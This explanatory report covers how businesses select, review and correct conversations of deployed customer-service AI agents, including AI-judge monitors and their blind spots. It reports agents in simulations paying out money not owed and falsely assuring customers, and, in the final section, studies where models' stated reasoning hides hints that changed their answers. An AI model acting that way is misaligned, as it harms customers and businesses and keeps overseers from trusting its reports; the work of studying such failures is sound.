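# Human feedback and coaching tools for correcting deployed AI customer-service agents

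## What a customer-service AI agent consists of and who can change it

A customer-service AI agent is software that runs on a large language model, talks to a company's customers and can act for them, for example by looking up an order or issuing a refund. In this report, the vendor is the company that sells the agent platform, and the business is the company that uses the agent to serve its customers. When the agent cannot resolve a request, it passes the conversation to human support staff, which vendors call a handoff.

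Vendors also supply tools for correcting the agent after launch. A reviewer is a person at the business who reads conversations, marks what went wrong and tells the agent what to do differently. Any change of this kind is a correction, and coaching means giving corrections by commenting on past conversations. Ada's help page *Coaching* describes coaching as a way to enhance an agent's training, and advises businesses to set up the agent's knowledge, tools and processes first. "Training" is used loosely here, because most coaching changes the material around the language model and leaves the model itself unchanged.

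### One message, step by step

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial that uses a support agent as its running example, describes a system with a language model at its centre. The model takes in text, computes how likely each possible next token (a fragment of text) is, and writes a reply one token at a time. The system also includes written instructions, a store of searchable documents and memory, tools such as order lookup or refunds, and guardrails, which are checks that can block or redirect a step. An ordinary program, called the loop, connects these parts. It assembles a text for the model, interprets the model's output as an action, carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

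Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken and asks for a refund. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine* describes how Fin, the agent Intercom sells, handles such a message. Fin first filters out requests it should not answer, such as attempts to extract confidential data. It rewords the message if the meaning is unclear, and checks whether the business has set up a fixed automation or a fixed answer for the topic. Then it searches customer data and the knowledge base, which contains the articles and policies the business has approved as sources, and determines whether the request calls for an action in another system. The language model receives the reworded question and the search results, and produces an answer, an action or a question back to the customer. Before sending a drafted answer, Fin checks it against the original question and the source material. If the message fails a safety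 requirement at any stage, Fin tells the customer that it cannot answer and hands off the conversation.

Other systems divide the work differently. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed agent in which the model can only answer, ask for clarification or hand off. Three parallel searches, one by keyword and two by meaning, find candidate articles, and a second model (a reranker) puts them in order for the first to choose from. Meanwhile, a rule engine compares details of the customer's case with the business's policies and adds any matching rule to the candidates. Ordinary code enforces the hard limits. For example, the model can decide to ask the customer another question, but a counter in the program determines when it must stop asking.

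The trace is the record of what the agent retrieved, decided and did at each step. It matters because a wrong reply about the broken parcel could come from a missing article, a bad search, a misread policy or a faulty tool, and the reply often looks the same in all four cases.

### Fixed weights, changeable surroundings

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. These numbers normally do not change while the model serves customers. In *AGENT GYM*, a correction framework from Google Cloud, Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) describe this as a problem because the agent's behaviour is "frozen at deployment time" while the business's rules can still change. Like most coaching tools, their framework makes corrections outside the weights, where they take effect immediately and a person can read, edit or remove them.

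Most companies seem to use off-the-shelf models without training them further. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, in customer service and many other fields. Fourteen of them did this. Interviewees said that further training takes a lot of effort and would have to be repeated whenever the underlying model changed. The exact share has probably changed since those interviews in 2025.

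Customer-service vendors are a partial exception, because some train their own models. In *Fin AI Agent explained*, Sher lists separate Intercom models for finding content, ranking it, summarising the customer's issue and detecting when to hand off. Even with these models, a reviewer's comment can change the weights that serve customers only after the vendor trains and releases a new version.

Atlassian's *Welcome to the Customer Service Management app* likens coaching an agent to coaching support engineers. The comparison fits the reviewer's job, which is to read the conversation, say what was wrong and check again later, but it misleads about how the agent takes in a correction. A new employee who hears once that broken goods need no return will usually remember it, apply it to a cracked lid as well as a smashed vase, and ask when a case is unclear. The agent begins every conversation with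 the same weights, so a correction helps only if the system includes the corrected text in the model's input at the right moment, or if code enforces the rule without the model. One advantage is that a business can delete a correction completely, which nobody can do with an employee's habits. However, a bad correction can reach every conversation it applies to within minutes.

Giving an agent the right rule is also not enough. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had AI coding systems build support agents from simulated company records and then update them as policies changed. Simulated customers brought problems to these agents, and a program checked whether each ticket ended in the correct state. Across 15,571 conversations, the agent already had the rule it needed in most of the failed checks. Agents guessed at missing details, closed tickets early, or handed off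 when they should have asked a question. Many corrections amount to writing down a missing policy, which would not have fixed those failures.

### Who can see and change what

Four parties influence each conversation. The model developer trains the language model, the vendor builds the agent platform around it, the business configures the agent, and the customer talks to it.

| Party | Can usually see | Can change |
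| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Text sent to its model, within the limits of its contracts | The weights; the rules that nobody further down can override |
| Vendor | The full trace | The loop, the search, the built-in checks, the choice of model |
| Business | Conversations, and as much of the trace as the vendor displays | Articles, instructions, permitted actions, handoff rules |
| Customer | The agent's replies | Only what the customer writes in the conversation |

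A vendor can also be a model developer. OpenAI describes Intercom as building Fin on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, which is the usual arrangement between developer and vendor, but Intercom now also has its own language model, Fin Apex. According to The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026), Intercom claims that Fin Apex beats OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2.8 percent on resolution rate, the share of conversations counted as settled without human staff. Each vendor counts these differently, so the figure is hard to compare with other vendors' figures.

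Model developers decide in advance how much weight their models should give to what each party says. Anthropic trains its Claude models to trust Anthropic most, then "operators", the companies that build on the model, and then users, although it stresses that this is not a strict hierarchy. A vendor and a business would both count as operators. Operators usually give instructions through the system prompt, text placed before the conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking, with a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, so a business is not supposed to be able to coach an agent into breaking them.

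Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not as commands. If a reviewer writes "always offer a refund" in a help article, the instruction may therefore have less effect than it would in the system prompt. Vendors offer a separate place for such standing instructions, which they call guidance or custom instructions. A standing instruction is a written rule that the system gives the model whenever the rule could apply.

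A business using Atlassian's app can change the agent's identity and tone, its knowledge, the actions it can take, the guidance on how to reply, and the conditions for handoff, which is a fairly typical set of options. Reviewers can read transcripts and see how the agent interpreted messages, which content it retrieved and what it did. Permission to change the agent is sometimes separate from permission to read its conversations. Atlassian's Jira administrators, for example, can open every configuration screen but cannot see any conversations. The company suggests that the project administrator, who is responsible for the configuration, also review conversations and coach the agent, a role it calls the AI support manager.

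The customer sees much less. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, customers see the answer and some related questions, but not the matched rules or search scores. A customer can object, rephrase or ask for a person, but an objection affects later customers only if a reviewer or an automatic process picks it up. The model developer is also unlikely to learn from it. Intercom says that language-model providers do not train on its customers' data, and Pan and colleagues heard of similar contract terms in their interviews.

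### Why errors appear after launch

Omran and colleagues sort the failures of deployed agents into three kinds: a case arises that nobody foresaw, the agent misreads a rule and gets a whole category of cases wrong, or the rule changes. Their worked example is an agent that processes invoices, but Devanathan and colleagues measured much the same problems in simulated support desks.

On a simulated airline's support desk, agents that searched the original documents scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower on tickets where a rule had changed than on tickets with a new rule, because they could still find the old version. The gap was only 3 to 7 points for agents that worked from rewritten notes, in which the new rule had replaced the old one.

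Gaps in the policies did more harm than clutter. When the researchers deleted decisive clauses from two policies, the median pass rate fell by 15 points. One deleted clause named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Without it, the agent should have left the team field alone or handed off the ticket. Six of the seven coding systems built agents that failed all of these tickets. Those agents sent the request to a team that appeared only in a retired note and assured the customer that it had gone to the right place.

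Customers also affect how an agent behaves. Agents had a 66% pass rate with plain, cooperative simulated customers, but less than half that with ones who got a detail wrong and corrected it in their next message. Often the agent had already issued the payout or disabled the account key before the correction arrived. Each ticket came with only one type of customer, so some of the gap may reflect harder tickets. When ineligible customers politely asked for an exception, roughly nine in ten agents paid out money the company did not owe, even though the rule against it was on file. A business that tests its agent before launch with clear, straightforward questions will see few of these failures.

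Errors can also appear without any change by the business. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running because a newer one had broken their agent. The vendor Sierra warns in *The Agent Development Life Cycle*, an undated post from when GPT-4o was new, that prompts written for one model rarely produce the same results on a more powerful one.

### The same message, different outcomes

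An agent can handle a message correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday with nothing changed in between. The main reason is that the model's output is a set of probabilities, and the system usually draws from them at random. If the model gives each possible next token *i* a score z_i, the probability of choosing it is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that flattens the odds when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which the next token decides what the agent does. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 63.7% of the time, escalates the case 20.2% of the time, asks a clarifying question 14.2% of the time and denies the request 1.9% of the time. Halving the temperature raises the first figure to 86.9%. In a chatbot, one different token may only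 mean a different phrasing. Here it sends the customer down a different path, and every later step follows from that.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the system always picks the likeliest token, does not guarantee the same answer every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which an open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because of the load on the server. A busy server processes more requests together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Occasionally the rounding changes which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked. With specially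 written low-level code, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. Such code cannot remove all variation from a live agent, because the order database, the search results and the clock also change between runs.

A reviewer therefore learns very little by asking the question again. Even if nobody has fixed the toy agent that wrongly escalates about one time in five, it will get through three reruns in a row without that error about half the time (0.798³ ≈ 0.51).

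### The correction loop

Vendors present correction as a cycle, though they label the steps differently. Intercom's steps are train, test, deploy and analyze. Atlassian's cycle goes from reviewing conversations to saving a new version, testing it and publishing it. In vendor-neutral terms, a business selects conversations, reads them, makes a correction, tests it, releases it and monitors the results.

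People can't read every conversation, so they use a monitor, a standing filter that picks out conversations for review, often with a language model. Some of the reading and testing can also be done by an AI judge, a language model that scores or flags conversations against written criteria. Sierra's customers turn annotated conversations into regression tests, which they rerun after each change to check that old errors have not returned.

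The step in the middle, making the correction, leaves the most room for choice. Say the agent told the customer with the broken parcel to post it back, and the business dropped that requirement last month. The reviewer's correction could end up in any of these places:

- **The knowledge base.** Someone rewrites the returns article, and the agent finds the new text when it searches.
- **A standing instruction.** The business adds a rule that customers with damaged goods need not return them.
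- **A memory.** The system stores the correction with a description of the situation, and retrieves it only when a later conversation looks similar.
- **Code.** An engineer changes the refund tool so that it no longer waits for a return when the goods arrived damaged.
- **The weights.** The vendor or the model developer uses the corrected conversation, with many others, to train a later version of a model.

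## Choosing which conversations to review

To correct an agent, a business first has to find conversations that went wrong. It can pick conversations at random, filter for ones that look risky, or have an AI judge read them all and flag some for reviewers. Vendors tend to present filters and AI judges as replacements for random samples. Intercom's *Announcing Monitors* calls random sampling "a blunt tool", and Jiang (2025), writing for the vendor Decagon in *Watchtower*, argues that a business relying on spot checks is always behind. This criticism is fair when the aim is to find errors, but a random sample is still one of the best ways to measure how often the agent makes them.

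### What a random sample can show

If a fraction p of all conversations contains an error, a random sample of n conversations misses every one of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the sample a reviewer needs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once, a reviewer needs to read 299 random conversations if the error occurs in 1% of them, or 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations a week will see the 1% error in only about two weeks out of five.

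A reviewer who reads 300 random conversations and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of conversations reviewed. If the reviewer finds six errors, the best estimate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. Comparing two samples of this size, one from before a correction and one from after, would usually not show whether the correction had halved the error rate.

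These figures assume that reviewers notice every error they read, which they don't. In *Catching One in Five*, a study of a food-ordering agent (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people labelled the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and most of the disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed. If a reviewer notices 70% of errors, the sample needed to catch an error that occurs in 1% of conversations grows from 299 to 427.

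Reviewing 299 conversations is a lot of work. Intercom says that Fin resolves close to 2 million queries a week for almost 8,000 businesses, which is about 250 each on average and probably fewer for most of them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), trained annotators scored retail and telecom conversations on twelve measures, and each got through 10 to 15 a day. At that pace, one annotator would need 20 to 30 working days to review 299 conversations. A reviewer with a shorter form would be faster, but few businesses can find a one-in-a-thousand error by reading conversations at random.

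### Filters and Intercom's Monitors

Intercom uses a Monitor to select conversations for review and a scorecard to set out how to judge them. The company publishes much of its documentation under the name of its agent, Fin. According to Fin's *How to create a Monitor*, a business can set a Monitor to draw a random sample, say once a week, or to collect a targeted set. The business can filter conversations by topic, outcome, the procedure the agent ran or CX Score, Intercom's automatic rating of conversation quality. It can also describe what it wants in plain language, for example "the customer shows signs of financial vulnerability", and a language model decides whether each conversation matches. A Monitor can run continuously, on a schedule, or once over up to 90 days of past conversations.

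The wording of a plain-language criterion strongly affects which conversations it matches. Fin's *How to write effective Monitor & Scorecard criteria* recommends describing observable behaviour rather than inferred feelings, and including examples and explicit exclusions. For example, "customer requests a call back" can match someone who only asks to be connected to the security team, and adding the word "explicitly" prevents this. Before switching a Monitor on, a reviewer can run it on sample conversations, mark each result right or wrong, and see a pass rate. It would be better to count false alarms and misses separately, because a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time while a miss leaves an error in place.

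A good filter finds many more errors per hour of reading than a random sample does, but it can't give the overall error rate. Suppose a business has 10,000 conversations, filters for low CX Scores, gets 500, and finds that 100 of those (20%) are bad. The overall rate also depends on the 9,500 conversations nobody read. If 1% of them are bad, the total is 195, or about 2% of all conversations. If 5% are bad, the total is 575, or nearly 6%. To estimate the overall rate, the business has to read a random sample of the rest as well, then weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all conversations.

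The rate among conversations selected by a filter can also change even if the agent does not. If someone loosens the criterion, the filter selects more good conversations and quality appears to improve.

Intercom limits a Monitor's random sample to conversations with at least two messages from the agent and two from the customer. The sample therefore misses customers who ask one question, get a wrong answer and leave. This matters because a confident wrong answer gives a customer little reason to write again.

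### Scorecards and auto-review

A scorecard is a list of criteria, each with a description, a set of possible ratings and a weight. The description also serves as the prompt for the AI judge if the business wants AI to score that criterion. Perrott, in *Creating and configuring Scorecards*, gives an example in which accuracy gets 100% with a weight of 60, tone gets 50% with a weight of 30, and efficiency gets 100% with a weight of 10:

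(100 × 60 + 50 × 30 + 100 × 10) / (60 + 30 + 10) = 85%

With a pass threshold of 80%, this conversation passes. An average can hide a serious failure, so a business can mark a criterion as critical. A failing rating on that criterion reduces the whole score to zero.

People can score some criteria and AI can score others. If AI scores all of them, the business can turn on auto-review, which passes a conversation that meets every criterion without a person reading it. According to Fin's *What is the difference between a Monitor and a Scorecard?*, conversations that the AI judge fails go to follow-up, and those it can't score with confidence stay in the reviewers' queue. Reviewers can override any AI score, but the judge does not learn from the override, so it will probably repeat the mistake until someone rewrites the criterion.

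Auto-review saves the most work when the agent is doing well, because most conversations pass. It also means that reviewers mainly see conversations the judge has flagged. A business that uses it should still have people read a random sample of the passed conversations, since otherwise nobody will find out what the judge misses.

### When an AI judge reads everything

Decagon's *Watchtower* is a variant of the same idea. An AI judge reads every conversation, whether an AI agent or human support staff handled it, and compares it with criteria the business has written in plain language. It sorts flagged conversations into categories and can award points on several fields. Jiang argues that a keyword filter catches every mention of "credit card", harmless or not, while a language model can take context into account. That is a real advantage, but the judge can still misjudge a conversation it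 reads, so Jiang's promise that nothing will be missed does not follow.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations are bad, and that the judge flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

A reviewer who reads all 585 flagged conversations finds 90 bad ones, or about 15%, while 585 random conversations would contain only about six. Checking what the judge missed is much harder, because the reviewer would need to read over 2,000 unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten bad ones.

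As a measurement, the raw result is badly off, because the judge flags 5.85% of conversations when only 1% are bad. It is possible to correct for this. If c is the share of bad conversations the judge catches and a is the share of good ones it wrongly flags, then the flagged rate f and the true rate π are related by

f = cπ + a(1 − π)

and therefore

π = (f − a) / (c − a) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

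Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges and adds a confidence interval. To estimate c and a, people label a set of conversations and compare their labels with the judge's.

When the agent's errors are rare, the corrected estimate is sensitive to small changes in the judge's false-alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of good conversations instead of 5%, the same flagged rate implies that 2.2% are bad. If it wrongly flags 6%, the formula gives a negative number. Businesses will rarely know the false-alarm rate that precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4 judged whether two items from scientific peer reviews were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 true matches and wrongly accepted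 3 of the 94 other pairs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

To measure a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point with the judge in the table, people would have to label nearly 10,000 good conversations, while counting the errors in a random sample would mean reading about 1,500. Lee and colleagues find more generally that a corrected judge has the biggest advantage over human labels alone when the true rate is near 50%, and that the advantage shrinks towards the extremes. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they assessed did better than using the human labels directly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because c − a is close to zero.

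The correction also relies on c and a staying the same. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when more or fewer conversations are bad. But a new policy or model can change which kinds of error the agent makes, and a judge that was good at detecting the old kinds may be poor at detecting the new ones. The business would then need fresh labels.

### How closely AI judges agree with people

Simple agreement is a misleading score for a judge when errors are rare. A judge that flags nothing would agree with people on 99% of the conversations in the table, while the judge in the table agrees on only 95%. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa,

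κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. The judge that flags nothing has a κ of 0, and the one in the table has a κ of 0.25. Since κ depends on how common errors are, a figure from a test set full of bad answers won't carry over to a business whose agent is mostly right.

On some tasks, AI judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour in AI responses, agreement (κ) was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, the judge agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other (0.63 against 0.56). However, the annotators could see the judge's written evidence, which may have biased them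 towards its verdict.

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) supports the same conclusion. An expert auditor labelled 522 summaries of support cases, and a GPT-4o judge agreed with the auditor more than ordinary human annotators did on almost every measure. It also worked about 15 times faster. The text given to the judge was enough to check whether each summary covered the customer's issue, recorded what support staff had promised, and stayed true to the conversation.

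Model judges are less reliable when they assess whether an answer is correct. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tests a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, a task close to what many support agents do. Agreement between GPT-5.4 and human raters was κ = 0.40 on whether answers stuck to the retrieved text, but only 0.14 on whether they were correct. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave an average correctness score of 1.44, while the human raters gave 1.24. A judge that scores correctness too generously will miss some of the wrong answers a business most wants to catch.

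Singh and colleagues compared human ratings of 242 retail and telecom conversations with ratings by two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. People and the judges gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns. The judges rated the user's experience about twice as high as people did, but on two safety measures in telecom, people's scores were three to six times as high as the judges'. These scores are averages over whole sets of conversations, so they don't show whether people and the judges objected to the same conversations. Both models are also fairly old now.

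Some of the disagreement comes from the questions. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The AI judge did much better on turns where people agreed.

It is also unclear how closely judges follow their criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 medical conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion but kept the answer the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for the other. A business can run this test on its own judge in an afternoon by reversing a criterion and rescoring the same conversations.

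Sierra's *Who monitors the monitors?* describes how the company checks the monitors that read every conversation. Each monitor starts from a precise definition and hand-picked examples from real conversations. Several models then judge the conversations, and the team compares the results with its own labels. Disagreements often show that a definition is too broad, too narrow or missing context, so the team puts the difficult cases back into the training and evaluation sets until the models agree consistently. Monitors that a business writes for itself go through the same process. Sierra gives no error rates, so an outsider can't tell how well this works.

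The team's labels are probably the most important part of that process, because models can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models score the same items, then had one of the five clarify the wording of the criteria the models disagreed on most. On a set of news summaries, the models then agreed with each other noticeably more, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Unlike Sierra, Han and Kim deliberately kept human labels out of the procedure.

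Intercom's Monitors have a "Refine wording" button that has AI rephrase a criterion, so the evidence on rewriting criteria is relevant here too. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) supports Intercom's advice to include concrete examples. Adding them raised agreement between the judge and people by 3 to 4% on pass-or-fail ratings, but having a model expand the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples cut agreement by 15 to 20%. When Han and Kim had a model rewrite criteria without adding anything new, they found no detectable change in agreement with people. The risk therefore seems to come from what the model adds, so a reviewer should check a refined criterion for conditions nobody asked for.

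### Errors outside the judge's view

Some errors don't show in the text the judge reads. According to Tyrangiel's *Monitors explained*, Intercom's AI scoring leaves out internal notes, AI summaries, and conversation tags and attributes. Monitors also can't access the knowledge base, the standing instructions or the procedures. For phone calls, the judge has the transcript but not the audio, so a human reviewer has to assess long silences and tone of voice.

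The biggest gap is that the judge has no access to the knowledge base. In the previous section's example, the agent tells a customer to post back a broken parcel after the business has dropped that requirement. The reply is polite, clear and on topic, and nothing in the transcript shows that it is wrong. A judge that receives only the transcript is unlikely to fail it, and with auto-review on, no person will check it. The business could write the returns rule into a scorecard criterion, but it can have at most 20 AI-scored criteria and would have to update the wording whenever the policy changed.

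When Intercom launched Monitors in March 2026, it said it was building a check against the knowledge base. Tyrangiel still lists the check as planned, and it does not seem to have shipped. The changelog from Fin (2026), which runs to November 2026, includes phone-call review and new permissions for Monitors but no knowledge-base check. Microsoft announced a similar evaluation against approved knowledge and business processes in *Dynamics 365 Customer Service* (2026), a notice from August, with a public preview planned for 30 October.

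A judge can also detect an error but have no suitable criterion for recording it. The food-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had a built-in judge with three criteria: intent, brand voice and personalisation. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of them. The judge could detect such problems, though. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, the only criterion broad enough to cover them. In one test, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy halfway through and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway, and the judge filed this under brand voice too.

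The developers had never connected these scores to the pass-or-fail check, which reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The correction formula doesn't help either, because the flagged rate was zero. The test conversations were computer-generated and deliberately difficult, so the judge would probably catch a larger share of the errors in ordinary traffic. But any scorecard can miss errors this way, because auto-review passes a conversation that meets all the criteria, even if it contains an error that no criterion covers. A business can find out which criteria are missing by having people read randomly chosen conversations.

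### Criteria that change during grading

A business can't simply write down all its criteria in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use a tool that builds automatic checks from written criteria and a person's grades. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two participants first required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this of only most names. Some participants also went back to change earlier grades.

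Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs, which change with a new model or prompt. Participants who had written their criteria first tended to regret it, and one suggested making everyone look at 20 examples before starting. It also makes sense to read example conversations before writing a scorecard.

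Drift also makes quality scores hard to compare over time. If reviewers become stricter in June about what counts as an accurate answer, the agent's score falls that month even if its answers are no worse. Intercom keeps no visible edit history for Monitors or scorecards, and someone who adds a criterion can choose whether to rescore past conversations or apply it only to future ones. Anyone reading the scores later may be unable to tell whether the agent got worse or the scorecard got stricter. A business can guard against this by keeping dated copies of its criteria and rescoring the same set of old conversations each time the criteria change.

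## Reading a conversation and finding the cause of an error

A low score or a flag identifies a bad conversation, but the reviewer still has to work out what went wrong, usually by reading the trace as well as the reply.

### What the reviewer sees

Gorgias' *Coach AI Agent and give feedback to improve its responses* describes a fairly typical review screen. Gorgias sells an agent for online shops, and its reviewers work through a list of closed conversations. A sidebar beside the transcript shows the sources the agent used. It lists skills first, which hold the agent's main instructions, then material such as help articles, web pages, products and orders. Reviewers can open the sources and can edit skills, guidance and help articles without leaving the conversation.

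The reviewer can also rate the conversation as bad, okay or good, choose reasons from a list and add a comment such as "should not have handed over". These ratings go to Gorgias and don't immediately change how the agent behaves. To change its behavior, the reviewer has to rate or edit individual sources, or answer the question "Was something missing?" by naming a source the agent should have used. The sidebar lists only the sources the agent did use, so a reviewer who doesn't already know that a better article exists won't find it there.

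A "Show reasoning" link under each of the agent's messages opens a summary of why the agent replied as it did, closed the conversation or handed it off. If the summary isn't enough, the reviewer can ask Gaia, an AI assistant, to "explain the handover" or "review response accuracy". Gaia reads the conversation and the agent's reasoning, explains what happened and recommends changes. Any user with at least a basic role can read the reasoning, but only leads and administrators can give feedback or ask Gaia about a conversation.

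Atlassian's *Review your AI agent's conversations* describes a screen with a list of conversations on the left and the selected one on the right. Real conversations, evaluation runs and the reviewer's own tests are in separate tabs, so reviewers don't mistake a test for a customer's complaint.

Sierra's Experience Manager puts more weight on annotation. Reviewers record whether the agent made the correct decision, used the right language and tone, and had the knowledge it needed. If the decision was wrong, they also write what the agent should have done. That last answer is probably the most valuable, since nobody can look for the cause of an error without knowing the right outcome. Sierra wants people who know the business's rules, such as customer experience managers, to answer these questions. Sierra's *Shipping and scaling AI agents* calls this manual review "just as important" as AI-based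 tools.

Sierra also says that its record of the reasoning behind every decision lets the platform "precisely identify why an agent may have misbehaved". It gives no figures to support this claim, and research on finding faulty steps suggests that such precision is hard to achieve.

### Working back from the wrong answer

Take the broken parcel again. The agent told the customer to post it back, although the business no longer requires this. A sensible way to find the cause is to follow the information on its way to the model and stop at the first thing that is wrong:

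1. Is the right answer written down anywhere? The reviewer should search the knowledge base by hand. If no article covers damaged goods, someone has to write one. If an article still tells customers to return them, it needs an update.
2. Did the agent's search find the article? The customer may have written "smashed" where the article has "damaged in transit", and the search missed the match. Writing another article would only create a duplicate. It is better to add the customer's wording to the existing one, or to ask the vendor to adjust the search.
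3. Were the instructions right, and did the agent follow them? An old standing instruction may still require a return before every refund, in which case someone should rewrite or delete it. If the instruction was right and the agent ignored it, clearer wording may help, but a rule that must never fail belongs in code.
4. Did the tools work? Perhaps the agent requested a refund without a return and the refund tool rejected the request because of an outdated setting. An engineer has to fix that, and the agent may need an instruction to hand off when the tool fails.
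5. If everything so far was in order, the model decided badly. For example, it had the right article but applied the paragraph on unwanted goods to broken ones. A more explicit standing instruction or a memory of the corrected case may help. If a wrong decision would be expensive, code can limit what the model is able to do.

The first check is much more accurate with access to the knowledge base. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) describe an Amazon system that diagnoses errors and recommends corrections. They tested it on 60 synthetic conversations with known faults, including missing articles, outdated articles, failed searches and badly described tools. When the fault was in the knowledge base's content, the system had to choose between creating an article and updating one. It chose correctly 33% of the time from the trace alone and 83% when it could also read the sources. At most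 23 conversations had such a fault, so the figures are rough, but the gap makes sense because a missing article and an outdated one look the same in a transcript, where the customer corrects the agent in both cases.

Many errors will get through the first four checks. For Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, a GPT-4o agent handled 115 simulated retail tasks, such as returns and changes to orders, and failed 39 of them. The researchers labelled each failure by hand:

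| Main cause | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| Agent lacked complete information at that point | 13 |
| Agent departed from its instructions or plan | 8 |
| Agent misread what a tool returned | 8 |
| Agent misunderstood what the customer wanted | 6 |
| No tool existed for the request | 2 |
| Agent invented or left out information | 1 |
| System failure | 1 |

The agent had the shop's policy from the start, so missing articles and failed searches could hardly occur. A business with an incomplete knowledge base will see more of both. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, the pattern fits what Devanathan and colleagues found in their simulated support desks, where agents usually had the rule they needed. The natural correction for the largest group in the table is to instruct the agent to ask the customer a question before acting.

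An agent may recover from its first mistake in a trace, so that mistake is not always the one to correct. For example, the agent may look up the wrong order, notice, and look up the right one. Barke and colleagues therefore define the critical failure as the earliest one from which the agent does not recover.

### Logged facts and stated reasons

A reviewer can treat the searches, retrieved articles and tool results in a trace as facts about what happened, because the program around the model logs them. But the model generates its reasoning before replying, and that text can leave out something that influenced the reply. Gorgias' summary describes this reasoning and Gaia reads it, so both may miss the same things.

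Zhao and colleagues rely heavily on the model's stated reasoning. When the model writes "According to the KB", their system treats this as a lead to a particular article and opens the article to check, which is a good habit for reviewers too.

Researchers usually test how faithful a model's stated reasoning is by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, and select the cases where it switches to the hinted answer. Then they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used this method with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

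Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, but Young's hints were more explicit and the definition of acknowledgment was broader, so the higher figure doesn't show that models have become more honest. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall, which is another reason not to rely on any single number.

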